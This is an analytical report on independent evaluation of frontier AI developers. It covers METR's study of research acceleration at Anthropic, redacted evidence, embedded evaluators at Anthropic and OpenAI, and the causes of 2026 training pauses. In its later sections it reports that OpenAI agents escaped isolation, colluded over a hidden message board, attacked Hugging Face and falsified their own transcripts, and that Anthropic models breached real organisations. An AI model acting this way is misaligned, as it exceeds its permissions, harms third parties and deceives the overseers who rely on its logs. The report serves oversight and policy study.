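| METR's main estimate, including unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's range under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate including all developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Employees' estimates of their own productivity | About 12 |

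The employees' figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR gave it very little weight. An engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for a training run, or may use the extra time on ideas that fail. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try many more.

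METR's overall judgement applies to well-specified tasks, and not every member of the team shared it. Progress on these tasks may exaggerate progress on open-ended work, because benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rise look larger. But Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it doesn't seem to have been looking for this result.

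### Had Anthropic crossed the line?

METR's figure of 1.9 compares Anthropic's current pace with its earlier pace, while Anthropic's August statement compared its current pace with what it would achieve without AI. These comparisons could give different answers, so METR's figure doesn't settle the question.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup and that other factors, such as hiring, made up the rest. On that estimate, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, which gives a factor of about 1.7. But AI was probably already helping before October 2025. If, for illustration, it had already been making research 1.2 times as fast, its full effect would be 1.2 × 1.72, or about 2.1. Even this modest assumption would move Anthropic across the threshold.

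Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that in her own opinion Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Others could disagree based on the same evidence.

A safety policy is more useful if it says what to do when nobody can tell whether the factor exceeds two. Anthropic may operate above the threshold for months without the planned safeguards if it waits until it is confident that the factor exceeds two, whereas acting as soon as two is plausible may mean spending money on security somewhat early. OpenAI took the more cautious approach with Astra in August, tightening its controls after deciding that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Because an early warning is meant to leave time to prepare, Anthropic's private report, as Brinsa describes it, would have justified similar caution.

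### Most of the best evidence is missing

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and say which findings depended on redacted information. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

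McCandlish defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

This is a serious argument, because if a training method had doubled the pace of research, publishing it could cause other developers to speed up too. But the same argument could justify withholding almost any good evidence about what is driving the acceleration. The company also has a commercial reason to make it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

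The redactions matter more because much of the hidden material had several plausible explanations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have found a mistake or a better explanation had they seen it. Instead, readers have to rely on METR's judgement much more than METR considers ideal.

Anthropic had redacted much less before. METR found the redactions in the 2025 pilot small and reasonable, and it persuaded Anthropic to describe some of the missing information about the computing power used to train Opus 4. In its review of four companies in early 2026, METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the redacted information was not important to its conclusions. This kind of review can therefore be done without heavy redaction, though research speed may be especially hard to discuss openly.

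Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. That would let someone other than METR check the evidence without publishing it where competitors could read it. But the lawmakers would need technical advisers and might have trouble keeping the material secret.

### Every review came after the decision

The table compares each review with the decision it concerned. For the August report, the decision was Anthropic's judgement that it had not reached the factor of two.

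| What METR reviewed | When the review appeared | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report on Opus 4 and 4.1 | October 2025, after release | Anthropic revised the report and suggested changes to future training |
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | March 2026, weeks after release | Anthropic revised the report |
| Automated research section of the February 2026 report | May 2026, months after release | METR expected Anthropic to revise the report |
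| August 2026 risk report | November 2026, about 12 weeks after Anthropic published the report | Anthropic promised its own analysis and new safety measures |

In the last case, McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stood relative to its policy. He also promised new steps to strengthen safety and security, but did not say whether METR's findings had prompted them or Anthropic had already planned them.

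METR's report listed three unreleased Anthropic models, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's August report covered events only up to 15 July, so it could not have assessed at least two of them. METR kept its estimate current by using data on the newer models, but Anthropic had already trained them by the time METR published, so the review could not affect the decision to train them.

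### Requiring the argument before training continues

Under OpenAI's proposal of September 2026, a developer would have to make an adequate written safety case before starting a frontier training run.

METR thought the conclusion of the February section on automated research was right but its evidence inadequate, and changed its mind only because of what people learned after release. Under a strict rule requiring an adequate case before release, Anthropic would have had to stop and gather better evidence, delaying a model that was probably safe. But the same rule would also stop a dangerous model with an equally weak case.

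A developer making a safety case for training has to rely more on what it can show beforehand, such as the strength of the barriers around the training environment and the reliability of the monitoring, because it can't cite months of uneventful public use. METR suggested in 2025 that Anthropic test its monitors on known incidents and on models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. A developer could do these tests before a large training run, and an outsider could check the results.

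Slowness is a bigger practical problem. The 2025 pilot took about ten weeks from the first official draft to publication, and METR spent eleven weeks on the acceleration study. Bot Mutiny puts the staff time for that study at about two and a half full-time people. A company with many training jobs can't wait that long for each one, and a model may change a lot in the meantime.

One possible solution is for a reviewer to approve a safety case for a class of training runs before any of them begin. The developer would then need a new review only if a run went beyond the agreed limits, for example by giving the model more powerful tools or using a weaker monitor. In the pilot, Anthropic's report similarly covered both Opus 4 and future models within a stated range, and METR agreed that the risk would be low throughout that range.

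An outsider would have to be able to check the limits. METR used non-public information about differences between the models to decide whether Opus 4.1 fell within Anthropic's range, and it could not directly verify the company's estimates of the effective computing power behind its models. A limit on internet access would be easier to test, but it would need to cover configuration flaws like the one OpenAI's model exploited in September.

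### Who would judge the case?

OpenAI can approve a safety case for Control Room, the gate it runs on its own research jobs, without an outsider's agreement. Its staff understand the systems best and can decide quickly, but they work for a company that loses time and money whenever they reject a safety case.

An outside evaluator would be more independent. METR could read the safety case for OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run under the November agreements, but it could only advise unless OpenAI agreed not to continue the run without METR's approval. A licensed verifier under the proposed FRONTIER Act couldn't stop a run by itself either.

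A workable arrangement might split the review between an outsider and the developer's staff. Before a large run, the outsider would decide whether to approve the general case and its limits. If the outsider rejected the case, the run would not start. During the run, the developer's staff would decide whether each job fell within the limits, and the outsider would later check a random sample of those decisions. A government body could hear appeals, so that a private evaluator didn't make the final decision about a developer's business.

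The rule would also need to specify what happens when the reviewer agrees with the developer's conclusion but finds the evidence for it inadequate, as METR did in May. An advisory reviewer can publish that opinion and leave the developer to act on it, but a reviewer whose approval is required has to decide whether to approve anyway. The safest default is to withhold approval until the evidence is adequate, as the FDA can with a drug trial, and to tell the developer which test is missing.

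## Evaluators working inside the company

METR's reviews of Anthropic's written reports appeared weeks or months after the decisions in question. An evaluator who works inside the company can hear about a decision before it is made. Suppose a research team proposes on Monday to let a new model edit the company's code, and managers will decide on Friday. An evaluator who reads the proposal on Tuesday can ask whether anyone has tested the monitoring while the team still has time to run the test. Someone who reviews the company's risk report two months later can ask the same question, but the model will have been editing code for most of that time.

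Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the advantage similarly. Embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys it, and talk directly to employees. This lets them check whether the company keeps its safety promises, as well as how its models behave.

Evaluators working inside a company may make it more careful even when they raise no objections. Staff don't know which documents an evaluator will read, so they have a reason to keep all of them accurate. An engineer who is worried about a launch can also tell an evaluator over lunch, which is easier than filing a formal complaint.

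### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called on the industry to slow the rate at which AI models improve, with embedded evaluators as the first step, according to Clubic's French news report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a matching pledge, promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

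That phrase could mean many things, because a recruiter and an engineer who runs training jobs are both employees but see very different parts of the company. The value of the pledges therefore depends on the detailed terms, which the two companies announced in October and November.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a developer's systems and the developer's own. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise, independence, enough access, and the freedom to publish what they find. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the three tiers into which Anthropic sorts evaluators.

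Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

In the second tier, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the evaluators can dispute them publicly. Evaluators in the third tier have similar publication rights and also get employee-like access.

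METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information, and details of model architecture.

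The last exception could matter for safety because a new architecture might let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that monitors can't read. Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work with its competitors. But Clubic reports that the company generally tries to share architectural details, with internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories defined beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. In return, the six evaluators work under enforceable agreements that separate them from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the evaluators' material.

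Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty will evaluate models, try to break their safeguards and assess their alignment. Anthropic will pay for this work, although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors. Apollo Research's pilot is the longest of those with a stated length. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that a model tries to undermine the people and systems that control it. They will ask whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's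 staff use the models, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests may have missed. METR can choose its own priorities within that run. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that this scope is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. The two have also agreed in principle on an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but not yet on what it will cover.

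Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on site, starting in early December. Transluce's staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They will also be able to read selected tests, safety cases and many transcripts from earlier runs. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and how any refusal affected its conclusions.

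The fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will also publish some findings, but according to ITPro, the main audience for its work is OpenAI's researchers. Its work could make training safer without telling the public much about whether OpenAI's decisions are sound.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. METR had said in October that evaluators running experiments on unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and computing systems as an employee who studies similar questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) uses that standard to criticise the pilots, and also objects that OpenAI often approves the individual evaluators and selects the staff they can interview. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI,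 but the assessors' own announcements support much of the criticism.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

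In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and the questions they will study, but thinks the pilots fall well short of Altman's pledge. He points out that none of the pilots will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most important gap, because an evaluator can learn a lot about one training run without finding out whether managers ignored a warning about another.

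Under the White House Accord, Google, Meta and xAI have promised independent review. Periodic visits would probably satisfy that promise, so the Accord doesn't by itself put evaluators inside a company.

### What evaluators can do before a decision

An evaluator with access to a company's files may still have no influence over its decisions. The evaluator also needs to hear about a decision early enough to affect it, question the people making it, and have someone else to turn to if they ignore a serious concern. Evaluators would have the most influence if they could also delay the decision.

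METR should see many of Anthropic's plans early, since it has access to roughly what the company's risk assessors see. But that access doesn't by itself entitle METR to be told about decisions. If two executives settle a question in a private conversation, an evaluator who reads the files may find only the result. Infobae's account of the agreement covers access, confidentiality and publication, but doesn't mention a seat in decision meetings or a power to delay anything. METR's main means of pressure appears to be publication, which could still deter a bad decision because executives know that METR may later describe what they did and what they knew at the time.

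Under the terms Transluce published, a dispute with OpenAI about access or redactions goes first to Transluce's contact at the company, and then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also raise concerns with the committee directly, and will give it an unredacted version of the findings.

This right is valuable because the committee would otherwise depend heavily on management for information. But if Transluce reports after six weeks and OpenAI releases a model in the third, the committee will learn of any problem too late to act before the release, unless Transluce raises it earlier.

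The published terms don't name a regulator that Transluce could take a concern to, and they bar it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce would have no obvious next step under the terms if it found something alarming in one of these models and the committee did nothing. By contrast, a licensed verifier under the proposed FRONTIER Act would have to alert the commerce secretary to an imminent catastrophic risk.

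Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It is to include information on how test results inform decisions to release models, which suggests that the first will concentrate on the tests themselves. The second may show whether OpenAI's leaders consider these tests when deciding whether to release a model.

A modest rule could close much of the gap without giving evaluators a veto. The developer could agree to give an embedded team at least five working days' notice of certain decisions, such as starting a large training run or giving an internal model new access. The team could ask for a written answer to an objection, and the developer would then be free to proceed. Five days might be enough for a team that already knew the company's systems, though a reviewer who had never seen them would need far longer.

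### What evaluators have to take on trust

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels help compare these arrangements. Level 1 is an audit of an AI system over a fixed period with limited access, much like the testing that developers already allow. At Levels 2 and 3, the auditor can check more and relies less on the company's claims. Level 4 is continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

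OpenAI's pilots look closest to the bottom of this scale, because they are short and OpenAI decides what each assessor sees. METR's position at Anthropic seems higher, but it is still well short of Level 4, because METR relies on Anthropic's computers and internal tools and would struggle to notice if someone kept an important document off those systems. To withstand deliberate deception, an auditor would need evidence that the company couldn't easily alter, such as records of computer use sent automatically from a data centre to the auditor.

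Apollo can also discover what the files leave out by talking to staff, but OpenAI's terms restrict these conversations. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish information from a discussion with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

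Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. The engineer may be mistaken, so Apollo has good reason to check. But if the logs are missing, Apollo has to ask OpenAI, which then learns what Apollo has heard and may be able to guess who said it. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would be better for employees who want to report problems.

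OpenAI's staff have a particular reason to be cautious. The company had recently fired three safety researchers closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration on safety. Mowshowitz warns that the dismissals, justified or not, may discourage others from speaking. All three researchers see the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls seeing outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why negotiation was needed at all, given what Altman had promised.

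### Four companies on a fixed schedule

METR has also tried a form of inside access that didn't require a permanent team at each company. For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, it examined whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have begun running without human knowledge or permission between 16 February and 16 March.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR sorted the evidence by the means, motive and opportunity that an agent would need. It then wrote a private report for each company and a public report on the industry as a whole. The companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR judged that agents plausibly could have started small operations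 of this kind, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

The schedule didn't depend on any product launch. Periodic review is well suited to internal deployment because a company can't avoid it by not releasing its best model. The review can also cover everything a company is doing with AI at once, including projects that no system card would mention. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

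The participants had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made small changes in response to their comments. This was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements, which required it to submit reports for approval.

But a company could withdraw without the public knowing, at any point before it approved the use of its private information. It could therefore have read METR's private report, disliked the findings and left. The public knows that four companies completed the process, but not whether a fifth started it. In the inspection model, silent withdrawal lowers the penalty for a bad result, because a company that expects embarrassment can avoid most of it by leaving.

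METR could fix this by naming the participants at the start and announcing any withdrawal. Some companies might then refuse to join, which is presumably why METR offered the option in a voluntary pilot. A legal duty to take part would remove the problem, since a company couldn't escape the review by leaving.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. A bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider, so the examiners work on its premises to spot dangerous behaviour before it harms the public.

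The comparison with bank examiners helps show what information evaluators can gain by working inside a company. A bank's quarterly accounts may look healthy while its traders take risks that will show up only a year later, and an examiner who talks to the risk managers every week is more likely to hear about them. Hirtle and colleagues found that closely supervised banks had fewer bad loans, which gives some support to the idea that close contact helps.

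The comparison with bank examiners is less useful for understanding power, because a bank can't remove examiners whose conclusions it dislikes, while METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

Even examiners with legal authority can become too respectful of the people they supervise. In a 2009 report on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Columbia University professor David Beim found that its supervisors had been too deferential to banks. An examiner who spends years in a bank's offices needs its staff to return calls and explain complicated products, and comes to see problems as they do. This can make the examiner reluctant to confront them, even without a bribe.

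METR has been unusually frank about feeling similar pressure during its four-company review. It wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with developers, and that this influenced the silent exit option and smaller judgements. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main question.

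Some of this is ordinary editorial care, and METR stands by its conclusions. But an evaluator with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about being invited back. Evaluators who share an office with the staff they assess may also feel more pressure.

Rotating evaluators between companies would help, though new arrivals would need time to learn how each company works. Someone outside the embedded team could also decide what goes into the final report. This is difficult at Anthropic because the six evaluators are separated from the rest of METR. The separation protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also prevents METR colleagues who have no daily contact with the company from examining the raw evidence and saying if the team has been too kind. METR could ask Anthropic to clear one or two senior reviewers who never work on site.

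### Six people at a large developer

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He told Global Security Mag that evaluators with access like an employee's also get as much material as an employee, including risk reviews, training records, incident reports and test results, and that a team of six that also designs its own tests will spend most of its time keeping up. He adds that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure.

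The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in gives his objection some support. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days on site at OpenAI, over three visits, examining a single incident that they knew about from the start. Even so, they had so much material to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement, they conceded, was significantly worse than a human researcher's. According to Mother Jones, one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

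Six people working full time on studies like METR's of research speed at Anthropic could finish roughly ten a year at the same pace. Ten studies are enough to examine the most important questions about a company, but far too few to follow every training job or every change in what an internal model is allowed to access.

However, an evaluator can influence behaviour without reading everything. A tax authority audits only a small share of returns, but people who don't know whether theirs will be audited still have a reason to be honest. The same could hold for safety cases if METR chose which ones to examine and Anthropic's staff couldn't predict the choice. The experiment with Gujarat's factories suggests that inspectors do even better when they know where to look. An embedded team can learn this from employees, so six people inside a company may find more than a larger group that visits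 once a year.

This reply works better for deterrence than for assurance. If METR examines 20 safety cases and finds no serious fault, it has good evidence about those 20 and weaker evidence about the hundreds it didn't examine. METR would have to explain how it chose the 20, or readers might take a clean report as a verdict on the whole company. Krell wants Anthropic to add embedded evaluators as its models become more capable. That seems right, because more capable models are likely to do more of the company's work and leave more records to check.

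### Public evidence before audits

Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, sees a more basic problem that more staff wouldn't solve. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that discussion of auditing and verification is ahead of the science. An auditor needs a precise claim to check, but most of what companies publish about the danger of losing control of AI is too vague to confirm or refute, and no company has made a set of public claims that covers all the important questions.

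An auditor can use logs to check whether a monitor read every action a model took in March. But nobody can check in the same way whether the model would try to escape human control if it had the chance. Researchers have no settled method for measuring this, and a model that scores well on alignment tests may simply have learned during training how to pass them.

Cotra therefore thinks outsiders should focus first on producing more and better evidence. They would work more like scientists, proposing ways a model might be dangerous, trying different methods to find out whether it is, and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but they could decide for themselves what the results mean.

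She expects publication to help the developers as well. Companies find it socially and legally difficult to share detailed safety methods privately with competitors, so they learn about each other's work mainly from public documents, which rarely contain enough detail for them to copy the methods. Publication would also let outside scientists take part in setting standards. These scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but would gain much less from faster development than a company's employees, so they might accept less risk. Other experts could also tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one by examining each one's evidence and methods.

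A defender of audits could answer that companies already make many promises precise enough to check. Anthropic has committed to deadlines for its risk reports, and OpenAI requires an approved safety case for certain research jobs. An auditor can check whether the companies keep these promises without first settling how to measure a model's goals. Cotra agrees that verification is valuable, so the disagreement is mostly about priorities. Priorities still matter because few people have the skills for either job, and confirming that a committee met takes up time an evaluator could use to test a model.

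Secrecy is a harder problem for Cotra's proposal. Anthropic argues that some relevant information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so instead of publishing it, the company lets evaluators see it and publish their reasoned conclusions. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in explained its methods but left out the instructions METR gave its AI agents, and she still thinks a careful reader could interpret the incident about as well as she could.

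Inside access worsens this conflict because the evidence only an embedded evaluator can obtain is often what the company most wants to keep private. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic was heavily redacted and appeared six weeks after Cotra's essay. Under Transluce's agreement, the public will not learn any results for the model that OpenAI uses only internally, which is the kind of model outsiders know least about. OpenAI could limit this restriction to details that would help a competitor or an attacker, and let Transluce publish whether the company's alignment tests had missed anything serious.

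## What led developers to pause or cancel work in 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta paused training, delayed models or cancelled a planned release. Decisions like these slow a developer down and cost it money, so they are a good place to look for the influence of outside reviewers. But they could also have other causes, including incidents, the company's own tests and pressure from politicians.

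The table gives the most likely trigger for each decision, based on the company's own explanation where it gave one.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Most likely trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Incident (Hugging Face breach) |
| 7 August | OpenAI put parts of its work on Astra on hold | Internal tests |
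| Announced 18 August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August | Incident and internal tests |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks | Probably the incidents it disclosed on 30 July |
| Disclosed 15 September | Meta delayed its Muse model | "Safety and security concerns" of unclear origin |
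| By 25 September | OpenAI paused most remaining work in which its most capable models use tools | Incident |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests |

Incidents and internal tests explain six of the seven decisions, and Meta's explanation is too general to classify.

### What stopped each company

The Hugging Face breach began in a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI had tried to isolate the AI agents from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages anyway, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

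Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's own security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and that staff linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI immediately stopped the riskiest research runs, then decided case by case which workloads could safely resume. Outside investigators did not reach an agreement with OpenAI until 29 July, so they can't have caused the first halt.

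OpenAI delayed Astra, which was not involved in the breach, after running its own tests of the model's cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay, which suggests that the government did not ask for it.

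The prospect of a fine in California may still have indirectly influenced the Astra decision. But OpenAI gave no legal reason for the hold and has a separate framework for California's requirements, so the case that the threat of a fine led to the hold is weak.

In its statement of 18 August, OpenAI gave both the breach and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. The statement does not show whether either alone would have led the company to pause training for two weeks.

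On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A month later, it described its halt to some testing and training in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The July disclosure came nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach. That admission may have prompted Anthropic to check its own records, or to publish what it already knew.

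Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed launching its Muse AI over safety concerns when he suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The delay helped his argument because it suggested that companies could be trusted to slow down when necessary. It is poor evidence about outside review because either Meta's staff or someone they had hired could have raised the concerns.

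Two news organisations link OpenAI's September pause to things that had already gone wrong, but they disagree about which ones. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the pause to the incident on 20 September, when a model in training reached the internet. The Associated Press instead linked it to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

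### Did an outside test help to stop GPT-6.1?

The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the case most likely to show an outsider's influence. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. AISI had found a similar fault in GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI knew about that finding more than three weeks before news of the cancellation.

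OpenAI may have tested GPT-6.1 more thoroughly for this fault because AISI had found it in the previous model. An outside test can prompt a company to run its own, even if the company mentions only its own result.

However, OpenAI had another good reason to look for this fault. It had built its own test for it after the Hugging Face breach and was already reporting results on 1 September, so it might well have found the fault in GPT-6.1 without AISI. A record of when OpenAI designed the tests for GPT-6.1, and what reason its staff gave, would help settle the question.

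The cancellation did not hold the product line back for long. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

### The warnings before July

Outside reviewers had warned about this kind of danger well before the breach. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's systems for monitoring internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May, warned about unauthorised operations by agents inside four companies. The Decoder notes that METR had documented dozens of incidents across the major companies.

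The May report also found that agents often broke constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks, which Wijk and colleagues later cited. The July breach fits this description closely, because agents that couldn't succeed honestly kept looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and that these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board.

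METR had warned about a type of behaviour, but it could not have identified the model that would cause the breach, because its review period ended in mid-March and OpenAI began training that model in May or June. An OpenAI agent left its first unauthorised message for other agents on 12 May, a week before METR published. Reviews held every few months can miss a model that a company trains and starts testing between them.

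There is little sign that either OpenAI or Anthropic acted on the May warning in time. Before July, OpenAI monitored the reasoning of models in many of its largest training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in the hacking tests that led to the breach. It extended the monitoring afterwards, and attributed the change to the breach and Astra rather than to METR's report. Anthropic's faulty tests began before METR's report, and the company did not disclose the break-ins until ten weeks after the report.

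Acting on the warning could have made a large difference. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with the details of this incident in mind. But the company already had similar tools before July and had not applied them to these tests.

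### The decision to restart on 7 July

OpenAI had a chance to prevent the breach less than a week before it happened. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents crashed an internal service that supplied them with software. The security team opened an investigation the next day, and OpenAI paused some evaluations. It removed the weakness the team knew about, rebuilt the service and approved a restart on 7 July. Researchers then launched tens of thousands of agents.

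Another team had noticed in late May that an agent was using a message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of these findings, according to OpenAI's account. They treated a problem with the models' behaviour mainly as a fault in one piece of software. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites a *Time* report in which an OpenAI employee said that internally, "related incidents have been happening for a while."

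Reviewing the restart beforehand might have helped, but only if the reviewer had seen both teams' work. Someone who read only the security team's file would have found an outage and a sensible repair. An embedded evaluator who knew about the observations from May could have asked whether the agents would build another message board, which they did within about a day of the restart.

### Six days inside OpenAI

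On 28 July, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate serious misbehaviour by AI agents. According to The Decoder, the proposal calls on companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and submit the worst to deeper investigation, preferably by outsiders. The next day, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, agreed terms with OpenAI.

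The investigators' site visits were planned for two days but took six, ending on 16 August, because much of the evidence was missing at first.

OpenAI initially gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and then about 200 more. It had chosen these by searching for signs of the attack. On 3 August the investigators proposed a broader set of data but offered to continue without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue without it because collecting everything would take substantially longer.

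To measure how much they were missing, the investigators then drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to their source. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages concerning the attack. It traced 25 percent of them and, after allowing for sources the search had missed, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity.

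OpenAI then provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The final set of about 1,300 covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. It also changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They found falsified parts in about 7 percent of the transcripts, though every case they saw was a small experiment.

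If the investigation had ended after two days, the account would have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity and would have left out that discovery. The random check takes little effort, and other reviewers could copy it whenever a company selects the evidence.

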